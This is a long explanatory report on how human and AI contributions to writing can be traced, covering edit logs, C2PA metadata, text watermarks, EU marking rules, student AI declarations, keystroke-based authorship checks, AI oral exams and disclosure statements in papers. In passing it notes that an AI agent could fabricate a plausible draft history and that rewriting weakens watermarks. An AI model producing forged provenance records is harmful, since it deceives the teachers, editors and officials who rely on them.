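Three of Xiao's colleagues, all experienced researchers, used Reactant for over four months, each making at least 100 requests across at least three projects. One of them was puzzled by a passage in a paper written with a student and traced it through the history to an instruction from the student, which was so vague that the agent had also changed another file. A second colleague usually asked an AI agent to use the log to explain an old sentence, then opened the history to confirm the answer. Xiao collected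 these accounts in informal conversations and did not compare Reactant with other tools. The accounts show that the log was useful to people who already wanted one.

Other writing tools record different things:

- HaLLMark links a writer's prompts to the text the writer adopted, and separates help with editing from the generation of new text.
- DraftMarks saves successive versions of a document and lets readers see the revisions and where individual phrases came from.
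- Grammarly Authorship distinguishes typed, pasted and AI-assisted text and can replay the session, but only in the applications it supports.

According to Xiao, research on HaLLMark found that seeing the AI's contributions helped writers reflect on their use of it and keep a sense of control and ownership. Writers already know roughly what they did, so an outsider who relies on the same log has to trust much more of it than they do.

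### What people made of their own history

In *Who Shaped What?*, Sahni, Dierk and colleagues (2026) studied how people judge their own contribution when they can look back at a full record. They built an image editor called Roop, which suggests changes to parts of a picture and logs how the user responds. Twenty employees of a large software company, half of them novices at image editing, each edited two pictures for about 15 minutes. For one picture they decided what to change themselves, and for the other Roop also made suggestions. Afterwards they rated their role in the creative decisions from 1 (the AI made them all) to 7.

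Participants' median rating of their own contribution was 5 when they chose the edits themselves and 4 when Roop suggested them. Fourteen of the 20 rated it lower with suggestions, four rated it higher and two rated it the same. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046), and the two tasks also used different pictures and target moods.

Participants then circled the parts of the Roop picture that they considered their own work, the AI's or shared. They did this before seeing the log, which was summarised as a heat map. Roop scored each region by adding up the person's chat messages, the suggestions they previewed and their requests for more options, plus one point for rejecting a suggestion and one for applying it. The colours depended on rank, so if only two regions had scores, 7 and 6, they would get the hottest and coldest colours. Any region that a person had painted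 with a brush and given a typed instruction automatically got the hottest colour.

Six participants reconsidered something they had overlooked. One had marked the buildings as mostly the AI's work, then saw several of their own opinions in the log and wanted to change the label to shared. Another was reminded of a forgotten request about the road but still gave the AI credit for it. That participant had asked for change after change, become frustrated and accepted a result they did not want. A third, who had also corrected the AI repeatedly, saw the corrections as proof that they had done "the heavy lifting". A log of repeated corrections looks much the same in both cases.

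Eleven participants distinguished deciding to make a change from deciding how it would look. One wanted zombies in the picture but had no particular zombies in mind. Another, who had asked for cement and wreckage, agreed that the map accurately showed where they had worked, but called it "too simple of a calculation" and left their own labels unchanged. A more detailed map would not have helped, because the human and AI decisions affected the same parts of the picture.

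Some of these objections concern Roop's scoring, especially the rule for the brush. The researchers had also described the colours to participants in terms of human and AI effort, which invited them to read the map as a division of credit. The interview itself may have prompted second thoughts. Even so, some participants accepted every logged event as accurate and still disagreed about credit, which shows that an accurate log does not always settle the question of contribution.

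### Marks that software can read

Reactant and Roop keep their records separately from the finished work. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media organisations, maintains a standard for attaching the record to the file. Software that creates or edits a picture records what it did, adds a digital fingerprint of the file, and signs both with a secret key. Anyone can check whose key signed the record and whether the file has changed since. The next program to edit the picture can add its own signed entry.

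The record can include a label for the kind of source, using a vocabulary from the news industry's standards body, IPTC. In a comment on Eden's *Metadata for AI Generated Outputs*, a blogger describes using three of these labels on web articles: *digitalCreation* for his own writing, *trainedAlgorithmicMedia* for AI writing, and *compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia* for anything in between. This scheme gives the same label to the analyst who supplied three findings and to a student who changed a few words of a chatbot's essay.

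Plain text cannot carry such metadata, because the metadata stays with the file when someone copies the words into an email. A watermark is copied along with the text because it is part of the words themselves. In one common method, a secret key splits the possible next tokens into a favoured half and an unfavoured half at every step, and the model is made slightly more likely to choose a favoured token. About 50% of the tokens in ordinary text are favoured. If 60% are favoured in a marked text, a passage of 1,000 tokens has about 600 favoured ones instead of 500, which would happen by chance in fewer than one in a billion texts. A passage of 200 tokens has about 120 instead of 100, which would happen by chance in roughly one text in 350.

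This weakness is why the European rules include a threshold. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide generative AI to mark its output so that software can recognise it. According to Faegre Drinker (2026), systems already on the market had until 2 December, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) introduced a voluntary code for meeting this duty. A separate rule covers people who publish AI text on matters of public interest.

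The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, sets out two layers of marking, signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark, for pictures, audio, video and text stored in a file format that can hold metadata. For free-form text, a watermark alone is enough. Providers must apply it to any such text longer than 200 tokens (about 150 words), even though it is less reliable at that length than in very long text. Very short text is exempt. If the analyst had asked for the briefing note one 120-word paragraph at a time, the note might have contained no watermark.

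Suppose instead that the model wrote a 1,000-token note in one go and the analyst rewrote 15% of it. The share of favoured tokens would fall from 60% to about 58.5%, which is still far beyond chance, so the watermark would be good evidence that an AI system wrote much of the text. But the reading would be almost the same if someone had typed a one-line request and changed 15% of the output at random, because the findings, the correction and the signature don't affect it.

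The code encourages companies to add details to the metadata, such as the name of the AI system, the time, and the type of operation (removing an object from a photograph, for example). Companies may also report what proportion of a work their system generated or altered. These details describe the AI's part. The person's part can be estimated from them only by subtracting the AI's share, and the unmarked remainder could also come from another company's model or an old document.

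For similar reasons, a missing mark does not prove that a person wrote a text. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that content in circulation before 2 August 2026 does not need marks. Paul, Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content* lists exceptions for systems that help with standard editing, which the European Commission says includes spelling and grammar correction, or that do not substantially alter the user's input. Heavy rewriting also weakens a watermark, and some providers may fail to mark their output.

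A detector covers only one company's systems, because each company has to provide the means of recognising its own output. The minister could therefore get a negative result from one company's detector for a note written by a competitor's model. The code also lets companies restrict text-watermark detectors to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists and universities, because the results can mislead.

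### Labels that people declare

Makers can instead label the work themselves. Weekly (2026) proposed an attribute called *ai-disclosure* for HTML, the language of web pages. It works on parts of a page, so a newspaper could put one label on an article and another on the summary beside it. Its four values are *none*, *ai-assisted*, *ai-generated* and *autonomous*. Weekly presents the attribute as a voluntary declaration that complements C2PA's cryptographic check. IETF's *AI Content Disclosure Header* (2025), an earlier draft for labelling a whole web response, has expired.

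W3C's AI Content Disclosure Community Group, the discussion group now developing the idea, scheduled a vote on ratifying its final draft report for 5 October 2026. W3C hosts the group but does not endorse its work. The group describes a scale from entirely human text, through AI-assisted text and AI text that a person has reviewed, to text with no human oversight. This scale combines how a text was written with whether anyone checked it, so an article that a person drafted with AI help and nobody checked has no obvious place on it.

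When Weekly presented the proposal to W3C's *Web & AI Interest Group* (2026) in March, one participant asked where *ai-assisted* ends and *ai-generated* begins. Weekly agreed that this was probably the fuzziest part of the proposal and wondered whether the answer depended on who wrote the first draft. The participant replied that someone might give an AI very rough bullet points and get a finished memo back. The briefing note is such a case, and a first-draft rule would label it *ai-generated*, the same label it would get if the analyst had typed only a title.

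Another participant asked what incentive anyone would have to use the labels. Weekly, who asked what would happen to people who lied, suggested greater visibility as a reward and regulation as a penalty. Weekly also expects all web content to have at least some AI assistance within a few years. If that happens, readers will no longer learn much from the label *ai-assisted*, and people will be more tempted to use *none* falsely.

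Xexéo's six scales rate different aspects of the work separately instead of combining them into one value. They apply to anything from a whole document down to a paragraph, and a short version uses only three of them: changes to form, method of generation, and review. Xexéo labels his own article F4 (an existing text underwent global restructuring), G4 (an iterative conversation with AI generated it), E3 (a person reviewed all of it), I4 (the AI helped with concepts and argument), C2 (the author guided the interaction), and T2 (prompts or excerpts are available). The I4 label records that AI influenced the ideas, which a label based on wording would not show.

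The scales are hard to apply to the briefing note. The analyst gave a detailed prompt, which suggests G3. But control could be C2, a guided interaction, or C3, where the AI produces most of the content and a person selects or lightly modifies it. The 150 words may seem a light modification if one considers the adjectives, but not if one considers the false claim. An outsider can test traceability, however. If the analyst declares T3, which means full logs, the name of the model and intermediate versions, the minister can ask to see them.

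### Who acted, on which text, and why

If the minister does ask, the log identifies an account, a device or a signing key, and the minister has to assume that the analyst was using it. A colleague at the analyst's desk would leave the same entries. Reactant can record which AI model handled a request, but not who typed it.

The minister can check more confidently that the log belongs to this note. Reactant stores each version under a hash, a short code calculated from the text that changes if even one letter does. If the signed note has the same hash as the last version in the log, the log ends with this text. The log may still be incomplete, because the analyst could have worked everything out with a second chatbot and pasted the result into the file before logging began. Reactant would then treat it as the starting text. An AI agent could also write a convincing series of drafts afterwards.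 A trusted outside timestamp on each version would make that much harder, since the drafts would have to exist on the right dates.

A good log can still rule out some possibilities. In Amin and colleagues' example of two people with identical transcripts, a typing log could distinguish them. The notes of the one who worked out her own claims would grow over an hour, with false starts, while the other person's would appear in a single paste. The log could not distinguish her from someone who read a chatbot's answer on a phone and slowly retyped it. Some schools watch students as they write partly for this reason.

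Thinking is even harder to record. The log contains the 150 words the analyst changed but has no entries for the other 850, so it doesn't show whether the analyst checked each sentence against the sources or never read past the first page. Clicking "accept" can mean that someone agreed, was in a hurry or, as with the road in the image study, gave up. Designers of AI tools have mostly not tried to record the difference. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 198 published systems for people working with AI and found that they rarely track who shaped the intention behind a result, and almost never distinguish a tentative preference from a firm decision.

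Sahni and colleagues suggest that creators attach short explanations to the steps that matter, and that the software keep these visibly separate from the logged events. The analyst could note beside the deletion which source contradicted the false claim. The minister would still have to trust that this was the reason for the deletion, but could check whether the source does contradict the claim. That makes the explanation more useful than a general statement that the analyst reviewed the note. Sahni and colleagues have not tested whether such explanations help the people who receive the work.

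### The privacy cost

The more completely a log records a person's work, the more it reveals about them. Reactant keeps the exact text before and after each request, so the name of a confidential source can remain in the history after the writer deletes it. The colleague who traced the vague instruction could read the student's requests only because the student had been using the same tool. A prompt log may also contain personal data, unpublished results, and questions the writer would have been embarrassed to ask a colleague.

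Partly for this reason, the EU code makes logging optional. A company that logs must keep only the output, protect journalists' sources, let users control what it stores and for how long, and delete the logs once they have served their purpose. The code states that it creates no general commitment to keep prompts. Similarly, a company that checks an uploaded text for its marks must delete the text immediately afterwards. On request, it must offer a signed result with the text's hash and the time, so an editor can later show that an article was checked even though the company did not keep it.

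These are sensible limits on what AI companies may collect, but they leave out the part of the record that matters most for human contribution. A company that followed them could confirm that its model wrote most of the briefing note, but it would not have to keep the request containing the three findings. The analyst would have to save the conversation to show later where the findings came from.

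## How do schools and universities find out what a student did?

If the briefing note were coursework, a saved chat could show the teacher that the three findings came from the student. But the teacher also has to know what the student can do, and good work is weak evidence of that.

*Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026) shows that working code can be weak evidence of a student's understanding. The study covered 247 students in an operating systems course at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, who could use AI to write their programs. On the two exercises with automatic tests, the median score was 100. When an AI examiner questioned the students about their own code for those exercises, their scores ranged from 15 to 100.

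Even before chatbots, some students handed in work they didn't fully understand. Sarne and colleagues cite research from 2021 in which about a third of beginners whose programs passed the tests struggled to explain them. AI has made this much easier. In UK surveys, 94% of undergraduates said in 2026 that they used AI to help with assessed work. According to The Decoder, the share who put AI text directly into that work rose from 3% in 2024 to 12% in 2026.

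### What students declare

Some universities ask students to submit a disclosure statement, usually called a declaration, with their work. In Kohli's *Disclosure or Disarray?*, a typical declaration covers which tools the student used, what prompts they entered, how they edited the output and whether they checked it.

An early study by Chahna Gonsalves of King's Business School in London found in 2024 that 74% of students who had used AI did not declare it, although the declaration form was mandatory. Loughborough University gives the figure as 74% of students, without saying that it covers only those who had used AI and so had something to declare. Gonsalves told Kohli that universities have no real way to verify declarations and that students have no compelling reason to be truthful.

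A chemistry instructor at Louisiana State University tried a stricter approach, described in *Development and introduction of a document disclosing AI-use* (Garcia Ramos, 2025). Students had to report every use of AI, including the exact prompts, the percentage of AI use and the reason. Those caught not reporting it got a zero for that task. In a general chemistry course, 60 of 238 students filed a disclosure form. The other 178 may not have used AI or may not have admitted it, and there is no way to tell from the forms.

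Some students were frank about how much they used AI. Garcia Ramos analysed the AI-use forms of 34 students who agreed to take part, three of them from a smaller honours course. About 56% reported using AI for 76–100% of the task, and many of the heavy users said they had run out of time. The details were less reliable. Students who had to copy out their exact prompts wrote things like "Every question" instead. One honours student reported 30% AI use on a worksheet but indicated on the same form that they had pasted in every question.

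Garcia Ramos treats the student's self-reported 30% as false. But the student may have believed it, since the stated purpose was to "generate some ideas" and nobody had defined what the percentage should count. A self-reported share has the same problem as a contribution score, and each student also chooses their own formula.

Declaration schemes in other courses had better results, according to the people who ran them. At the University of Cape Town, all the students in one course completed the declaration and only a handful seemed dishonest. An essay scheme described in Times Higher Education's *‘Don’t be sorry, just declare it’* was popular with 214 students over two runs of a course. However, a high completion rate is weak evidence of honesty, because a false declaration still counts as complete.

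Surveys give some idea of how many students break the rules. Times Higher Education's *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds* (2026) reports on a survey of more than 6,000 students at seven UK universities. Of those who used AI in their studies, 67% said they would not use it for any part of an assessment if told not to. Among habitual users, 5.2% admitted using it always or most of the time when they knew it was forbidden.

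Earlier figures from the same project were higher. Gow and Illingworth (2026) reported in *It is a temptation to get it to do the work…* that more than 10% of students used AI for all or most assessments even when told not to, and that another 20% sometimes did. The two reports may cover different groups, so it is uncertain how many students persistently use AI when told not to.

People may understate cheating even in an anonymous survey. To make it easier to admit, Igor Chirikov and his colleagues used indirect questions in a survey of more than 95,000 students at 20 public research universities. In an interview with Kapoor for UC Berkeley, Chirikov said that at least 9% of AI users had used it to cheat. The share was 26% among daily users and 7% among monthly users. The data are from spring 2024, and he expects AI use to be higher now.

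These surveys suggest that most students try to follow the rules, but they don't show whether a particular essay did. Declarations are also a poor basis for punishment because, as Jeannie Marie Paterson of the University of Melbourne pointed out to Kohli, a dishonest student who declares nothing would then do better than an honest one. Students also leave out AI use for reasons other than dishonesty, such as misreading the rules. kellywebbdavies, in *Proof or it didn’t happen*, argues that declarations combined with guesses from writing style can catch only "honest students or incompetent AI users".

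Even a complete and truthful declaration is limited as evidence of what a student did. An article in Times Higher Education argues that a table of prompts or a long appendix of transcripts does little to demonstrate judgement. A student could include many prompts without understanding any of the answers.

### Recording the work as it happens

An edit history keeps successive versions of a file. A typing log also records each keystroke and its timing. Provena, an add-on for the code editor Visual Studio Code, records both. A teacher can replay how the student's code developed and see in different colours which parts the student typed, pasted or edited in another application. Provena also calculates typing speed and how linear the work was, meaning the extent to which the student wrote from top to bottom without going back.

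For *I never knew what Provena did*, a February 2027 conference paper, Tran, Brown and Price (2027) asked students what they thought of Provena. Price designed Provena but did not code the survey answers. The students' introductory programming course for engineers prohibited AI and required everyone to use Provena, and 10% of each homework grade depended on the log arriving properly. The instructors did not use Provena to accuse anyone of cheating because nobody had yet measured how accurately it detects cheating, but only one of the two told the class so.

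The survey produced 73 usable responses from 158 students. Before reading any explanation, 66% said they understood why their instructor used Provena and 56% said they understood what data it collected. Their descriptions varied a good deal. Some thought it only looked for pasted text, others thought it counted keystrokes, and some learned what it did from the survey itself.

Students' beliefs about Provena affected how they felt. One student felt no pressure because they believed it only counted keystrokes. Another feared that getting the code right on the first try would look suspicious, though it does not.

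Most students who responded were willing to put up with Provena's recording. Seventy percent would be happy to keep using it if the bugs were fixed, and 67% said it made grading fairer. But only 37% thought it deterred other students from getting unauthorised help, and 60% still believed their classmates got such help at least somewhat often. Fewer than half the class responded, and those who did may have liked Provena more than those who didn't.

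A log of this kind gives a teacher some evidence of practice. It can show a student making an error, trying two fixes and finding the one that works. Beginners learn much of their programming this way. The survey did not test whether students learned more with Provena, or whether students whose logs showed more activity understood their programs better.

### Composing or copying?

Because a student can retype a chatbot's answer, researchers have looked for differences in typing rhythm between composing and copying. People tend to pause before the difficult parts when composing a sentence and to type more steadily when copying one.

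Condrey (2026), in *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification*, measures how closely a writer's pauses follow the complexity of the text. For each word or piece of a word, the method measures how complex the text is at that point (for example, its surprisal, or how unpredictable it is) and how long the writer paused before it. It then ranks both sets of values and calculates how well the rankings agree. A result of 1 would mean that longer pauses always came before more complex words, and 0 would mean no relation. Condrey gives typical values of 0.35–0.55 for composing and below 0.15 for copying.

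Those two ranges come mostly from different collections of typing, so differences in people and tasks may explain some of the gap. Condrey also trained a classifier on seven features of typing rhythm, using essays by 4,971 writers. It distinguished genuine samples from copied or forged ones with an AUROC of 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. That is useful for deciding which logs to look at, but far too weak to find a student guilty of misconduct. Condrey works for Writerslogic, a company named on the paper.

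The method may also give misleading results for some groups. Slow typists pause in the middle of routine words, and second-language writers may hesitate over vocabulary even when copying. Timing also means something different for people who use screen readers or eye-tracking, and someone who dictates a first draft leaves no keystrokes. A student who types up their own handwritten draft is also copying, but from their own work.

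*Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (Hao, 2026), a research review for the testing organisation ETS, finds that typing and revision patterns can substantially improve detection of AI writing when staff supervise the test and the software keeps detailed logs. Hao concludes that no generally applicable method is reliable for texts that combine human and AI writing. People can also fake typing patterns, so an ordinary-looking log does not prove that the work is original.

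### False accusations and being watched

Half of the students surveyed about Provena worried that it might wrongly treat their normal coding habits as suspicious, while only 22% felt pressure from being recorded. The first worry is reasonable, since Tran and colleagues describe an earlier typing log whose plagiarism check flagged nearly every file because the assignments began with starter code that students had to paste in.

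Students outside programming courses share this fear. HEPI (2026), a British higher education think tank, surveyed 1,054 undergraduates and found growing anxiety about accusations of misconduct. Roar News, the student newspaper at King's College London, reported the students' union's claim that the university was wrongly accusing many students of using AI. It also reported that the higher education ombudsman had warned universities about the limits of detectors.

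A record of how the work was done can help an accused student. Doyle Clayton's *AI and Academic Misconduct*, a law firm's guide for UK students, recommends keeping dated drafts, reading notes and version histories, since investigators look for evidence of how the work developed. Some Provena users also valued its log as proof of their honesty. Students who knew in advance to keep such records have an advantage, so a university that relies on them should tell all students at the start of the course.

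Recording can also change how students work. In the Provena survey, 14% of students said it made them less willing to experiment or make mistakes, and one reported feeling "like I needed to be right the first time". That is a real drawback in a beginners' course, even though most students did not report it.

Tran and colleagues recommend telling students what the software records and that messy work is expected, while keeping the detection rules private. They advise treating a flag as the start of a conversation with the student.

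### Asking the student

That conversation can also be the assessment. *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (2026), the report of a workshop for computing teachers, notes that live questioning works no matter how the student produced the submitted work. The most consistent objection was that it doesn't scale. Sarne and colleagues cite a course of 628 students in which 21 staff gave each student two five-minute oral exams. This took about 180 staff hours, or 17 minutes per student for ten minutes of questioning.

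Oral exams also have old problems with fairness. *Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (2026) lists examiner bias and the stress on students who find confrontation difficult. In research reviewed by *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026), examiners needed scripts to stay consistent, but students' stress fell after their first oral exam.

Two universities have tried using AI to question students about their work. At Bar-Ilan, an AI examiner reads the student's program and asks three questions about specific lines, making them harder or easier depending on the answers. Students type their answers on a locked-down computer, in a room with cameras but no supervisor, usually within 16 minutes. A second AI grades the transcript, and a third grades the code without seeing the exam. The exam counts for 75% of the exercise grade and the code for 25%. The system also judges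 whether the student seems to have written the code, but this doesn't affect the grade.

On the exercise chosen in advance for the main test, exam scores had no detectable correlation with the quality of the code (−0.07), but they did correlate with students' average grades across the degree (0.42). Random scores would not correlate with average grades, so the exam measured something real, which may partly have been general ability or skill at written explanation. Sarne and colleagues have not compared the exam's grades with those of human examiners.

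The AI made mistakes that people had to fix. Students filed 23 appeals, and teaching assistants upheld 16 of them, including all five that challenged the exam score. In 148 of 216 reviews of the third exercise, the AI deducted points for a fault in a file that the staff had supplied, so the course had to add 7 points to each affected code score.

Students could also ask to retake the exam, and their last grade counted. The median change in score was a gain of 11 points. Some students may have learned more in between, but a grade based on three questions depends a good deal on chance, so people who retake the exam after an unluckily low score tend to improve anyway.

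*Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (Ipeirotis and Rizakos, 2026) describes oral exams at New York University in which an AI voice questioned two classes, of 36 and 37 students, about their projects and a business case. Three language models graded each transcript separately, then read each other's reasons and revised their marks. In the first class, all three gave the same mark 29% of the time before this exchange and 74% afterwards.

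More agreement does not necessarily mean more accurate marks, since the models may have adopted each other's errors. The instructor and a teaching assistant also graded the first class and were more lenient than the models, but the instructor accepted most of the stricter marks after reading the evidence for them. Only a blind comparison could show whether those marks were correct or the models' reasons were just persuasive.

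The savings in staff time are clearer. Questioning the first class would have taken one examiner about 13 hours. Grading by the models cost $10.30 in total, while having two people examine and grade would have cost roughly $750. Setting up a new exam still takes four to eight hours, and staff have to check cases where the models disagree.

Some of the unfairness came from the software. The AI was supposed to choose one of eight business cases at random, but it picked the same one in six of the first seven exams, so early students could have tipped off later ones. For the second class, ordinary code chose the case. In that class, 63% of students found the exam more stressful than a written one, down from 83% in the first, and 56% considered the examiner fair, up from 33%. One student working in a second language said the hard part was expressing ideas in English under pressure, not the material.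 Some students with anxiety, however, found the AI less stressful than a typical exam.

### Supervised exams

Staff control the conditions of a supervised exam, so they don't have to determine where the work came from. The exam can also reveal that an earlier result was meaningless, without showing why. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (Topaz and Bahl, 2026) analyses a case at Brown University that became national news in the United States.

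Roberto Serrano, an economics professor, let his class take a closed-book midterm at home in spring 2026. The average was 96, although earlier midterms that he considered easier had averaged 65–80. Many papers proved one result by the same roundabout argument, which ChatGPT also gave when he entered the questions. He then announced a supervised final. Of the 86 students, 27 dropped the course or skipped the final. The other 59 averaged 95.7 on the midterm and 48.8 on the final. Serrano concluded that at least 50 students had cheated.

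Critics suggested innocent explanations, such as nerves or a harder final. Topaz and Bahl point out that these would lower most scores, but stronger students would still tend to score higher than weaker ones. They estimated that the correlation between midterm and final scores should then have been about 0.4–0.7. It was 0.06, so a student's midterm score was almost no use for predicting their final score.

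This could have happened because students submitted answers that were not their own, or because the final tested very different material. The scores are not enough to determine which happened or to identify any student who cheated. Because the final was supervised, Serrano could still cancel the midterm and rely mainly on the final without finding that any individual student had cheated, which is an important advantage of supervised work for teachers.

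Take-home exams were more informative before chatbots. Topaz and Bahl cite a pandemic-era study of about 2,000 students in which unsupervised scores had a correlation of 0.59 with the same students' supervised work. Princeton cut its take-home finals from 168 in spring 2025 to 49 a year later.

Chirikov warns that short, controlled exams test a narrow set of skills, while universities also teach things that require long engagement with the material. One solution is to separate secured tasks, which students do under controlled conditions, from open tasks, in which they may use AI. Bar-Ilan's course links the two by having students write a program however they like and then answer questions about it on a locked-down computer. Wonkhe (2026) found that students who felt AI helped them produce work without learning were the most likely to ask for assessment formats that make this impossible.

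### Which student learned more?

The student who typed an essay around an AI's thesis can rank above or below the one who directed an AI for a hundred turns, depending on the method.

| Method | Typed the essay; thesis from the AI | Directed the AI; typed none of the essay |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Mentions the thesis only if the student thinks it counts | Can describe the directing, but the teacher cannot easily check it |
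| Typing log | Looks like ordinary writing | Looks suspicious unless it includes the prompts |
| Oral defence | Goes badly if the student cannot defend the thesis | Goes well if the student understands the argument |
| Supervised essay | Shows whether the student can write and argue alone | Shows the same |

A typing log favours a student who practised writing sentences, while an oral defence favours one who may have learned the subject without learning to write. Neither result is necessarily wrong. A history teacher could reasonably rely on an oral defence, but a writing teacher would need a supervised essay, plus a log of longer assignments to show whether the student revises.

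## What do disclosure statements in scientific papers tell a reader?

Editors of scientific journals rely mainly on authors' disclosure statements. They seldom watch authors write or question them afterwards, as teachers can with students.

### What publishers ask for

*AI Disclosure with DAISY* (Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox, 2026) reviewed the AI policies of 11 major publishers, including Elsevier, Springer Nature, Wiley, the computing society ACM and the engineering society IEEE. All 11 forbid listing an AI system as a co-author. Authors typically have to disclose substantial uses, such as generating text, code, figures or ideas, but not help with grammar and basic editing. A disclosure should usually name the tool and say what it did and where. Publishers also hold the human authors responsible for the paper, including any mistakes the AI made.

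The disclosure statement is often the only place where a paper mentions AI's part in the work, because CRediT, the standard list of contributor roles, covers only people.

Publishers differ on which uses of AI authors must disclose. *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026), the report of a panel of journal editors, compares several policies. Wiley requires disclosure when AI substantially edits, develops or translates any part of a manuscript, but exempts basic spelling and grammar help. Elsevier asks authors to report the use of AI in research separately, in the methods section. The *Annals of Statistics* had no AI policy of its own when the panel met.

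Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences, which have their own rules. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, found disclosure policies at 35 of 65 leading conferences. Of these, 29 closely followed the policy of a professional society, most often the ACM, which tells authors to disclose if they are unsure. The AAAI, a society for AI research, asks for disclosure of any use. None of the four societies they examined specifies which details a statement should contain. The societies have revised their policies between one and four times since early 2023, mostly in small ways, although AI can now do far more of a researcher's work.

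If the analyst turned the briefing note into a paper, all of these rules would probably require a disclosure, because a model wrote 850 of the note's 1,000 words. A colleague who wrote every sentence and asked a chatbot to correct the grammar would have to disclose this under the AAAI's rule but not under Wiley's. Readers who find no statement therefore need to know the publisher's rule to interpret its absence.

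### Did the policies change anything?

He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, collected the AI policies of 5,114 highly ranked journals in January 2025. Of these, 3,556 required disclosure, 27 banned AI, and two allowed it without disclosure, so about 70% had a policy. He and Bu could not identify a policy for the other 1,529. By October 2025, nearly 800 more journals required disclosure.

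He and Bu also estimated how much AI text appeared in the abstracts of 5.2 million papers published between January 2021 and June 2025. Their main method relies on chatbots using certain adjectives more often than people do. Suppose an adjective appears in 1% of human-written abstracts and 9% of AI-written ones. If it appears in 3% of this month's abstracts, about a quarter of the month's abstracts are AI-written, because 0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 9% = 3%. The real method combines many adjectives to produce an estimate for a whole group of papers, and it cannot identify any single paper as AI-written.

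The estimated share of AI text rose sharply from 2023, at about the same rate in journals with and without policies. He and Bu call this a failure, but only 27 of the journals had tried to stop authors from using AI. The other journals with policies allowed it, and nearly all of them asked authors to disclose it, so there was little reason to expect those policies to reduce AI use. He and Bu acknowledge that the real aim may be to regulate AI use rather than prevent it. They also don't know when each journal adopted its policy, so some policies may be too recent to have affected the papers they studied.

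He and Bu searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found 76 that disclosed AI help with writing, or 0.1%. The rate rose from 0.01% at the start of 2023 to 0.43% in the first three months of 2025. In that quarter, the estimated share of AI content was still about 40 times the disclosure rate, or roughly 17%.

He and Bu describe this as one disclosure for every 40 papers that show signs of AI use. The other 39 did not necessarily break a rule, because the method cannot distinguish a paper that a chatbot wrote from one that it lightly polished, and many publishers exempt light polishing. Some of the papers also appeared in journals that had no policy.

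Two thirds of the 76 papers appeared in journals with AI policies, which is close to the share of journals that had one (70%). This is little evidence that the policies prompted the disclosures. But there are only 76 papers, and some journals publish many more papers than others.

### What computer scientists disclose

Disclosure is much more common in computer science. Mohapatra and Pruthi used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to find and classify disclosure statements in 19,525 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, and 3,216 papers accepted by EMNLP 2025, a conference on language technology. The model found 13,867 statements, in 64% of the ICLR papers and 40% of the EMNLP papers. In a test of 100 papers, it made no errors in finding the statements but was somewhat less accurate in labelling the tasks they mentioned.

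Mohapatra and Pruthi also asked 109 computer science researchers to rate how necessary it was to disclose AI use for each of 21 research tasks, from 1 (not necessary) to 5 (always necessary). The table compares some of their ratings with the share of disclosure statements that mentioned each task.

| Task | Need to disclose, 1–5 | Share of ICLR statements | Share of EMNLP statements |
|---|---|---|---|
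| Generating synthetic data | 4.02 | 2.1% | 2.5% |
| Translating a paper | 3.31 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Writing or editing code | 2.96 | 16.1% | 23.3% |
| Editing a paper for readability | Below 2.5 | 96.5% | 81.4% |

Authors mostly disclosed a use that the surveyed researchers thought rarely needed disclosing. Authors may hide more important uses, or few of them may have had AI generate data or translate a paper. Mohapatra and Pruthi had no independent record of what the authors did, so the statements alone don't show which explanation is right.

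The survey respondents also cared about how much the person had done. Their ratings rose by an average of 0.49 points when the AI did most of the work under loose supervision, and fell by 0.44 when the author did most of the work and checked the AI closely. A statement that lists only the tools and tasks omits how much the author did and how closely they checked the AI.

Most respondents (71%) expected authors to state that they took responsibility for the work, but only 23% of the ICLR statements and 2% of the EMNLP statements did so. The difference between the conferences may come partly from their forms. ICLR encouraged a separate section in the paper, while EMNLP also accepted an answer in its submission checklist, and 91% of EMNLP statements were only one or two sentences long. Omitting the statement of responsibility matters less than the low percentages suggest, since conferences generally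 hold authors responsible either way.

Mohapatra and Pruthi found the same three-paragraph statement, word for word, in 95 ICLR submissions. According to the statement, a language model helped with wording and grammar but had no part in the ideas, methods or experimental design, and the authors take full responsibility. Overlapping authorship did not account for the repetition. The detector Pangram labelled the statement AI-generated, so some authors may have asked a chatbot to write their disclosure.

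The copied statement contains all the details the survey respondents wanted, so it would score highly on a checklist. It may be accurate for some of the 95 papers, since editing is the use authors disclose most often, but readers cannot tell which ones. So many unrelated teams are unlikely to have used AI in exactly the same way. The 95 copies make up less than 1% of the ICLR statements, although this count excludes any reworded copies.

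### Why the rates run from 0.1% to 64%

*What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026), a study of 1.8 million engineering articles, found that 1.1% of articles in 2024 and 3.7% in 2025 included a statement that the authors had used a named AI tool on the text.

| Study | Papers | What it counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and Bu | Leading journals in all fields, 2023 to early 2025 | Writing help, declared in the methods or acknowledgements | 0.1% (0.43% in the last quarter) |
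| *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* | Engineering journals, 2025 | AI use on the text, declared anywhere outside the reference list | 3.7% |
| Mohapatra and Pruthi | Papers accepted by EMNLP 2025 | Any AI use, declared in the paper or checklist | 40% |
| Mohapatra and Pruthi | Papers submitted to ICLR 2026 | Any AI use, declared in the paper | 64% |

He and Bu counted only help with writing, but this explains very little of the gap. Since 96.5% of the ICLR statements mention editing, counting only those would lower ICLR's rate from 64% to about 62%.

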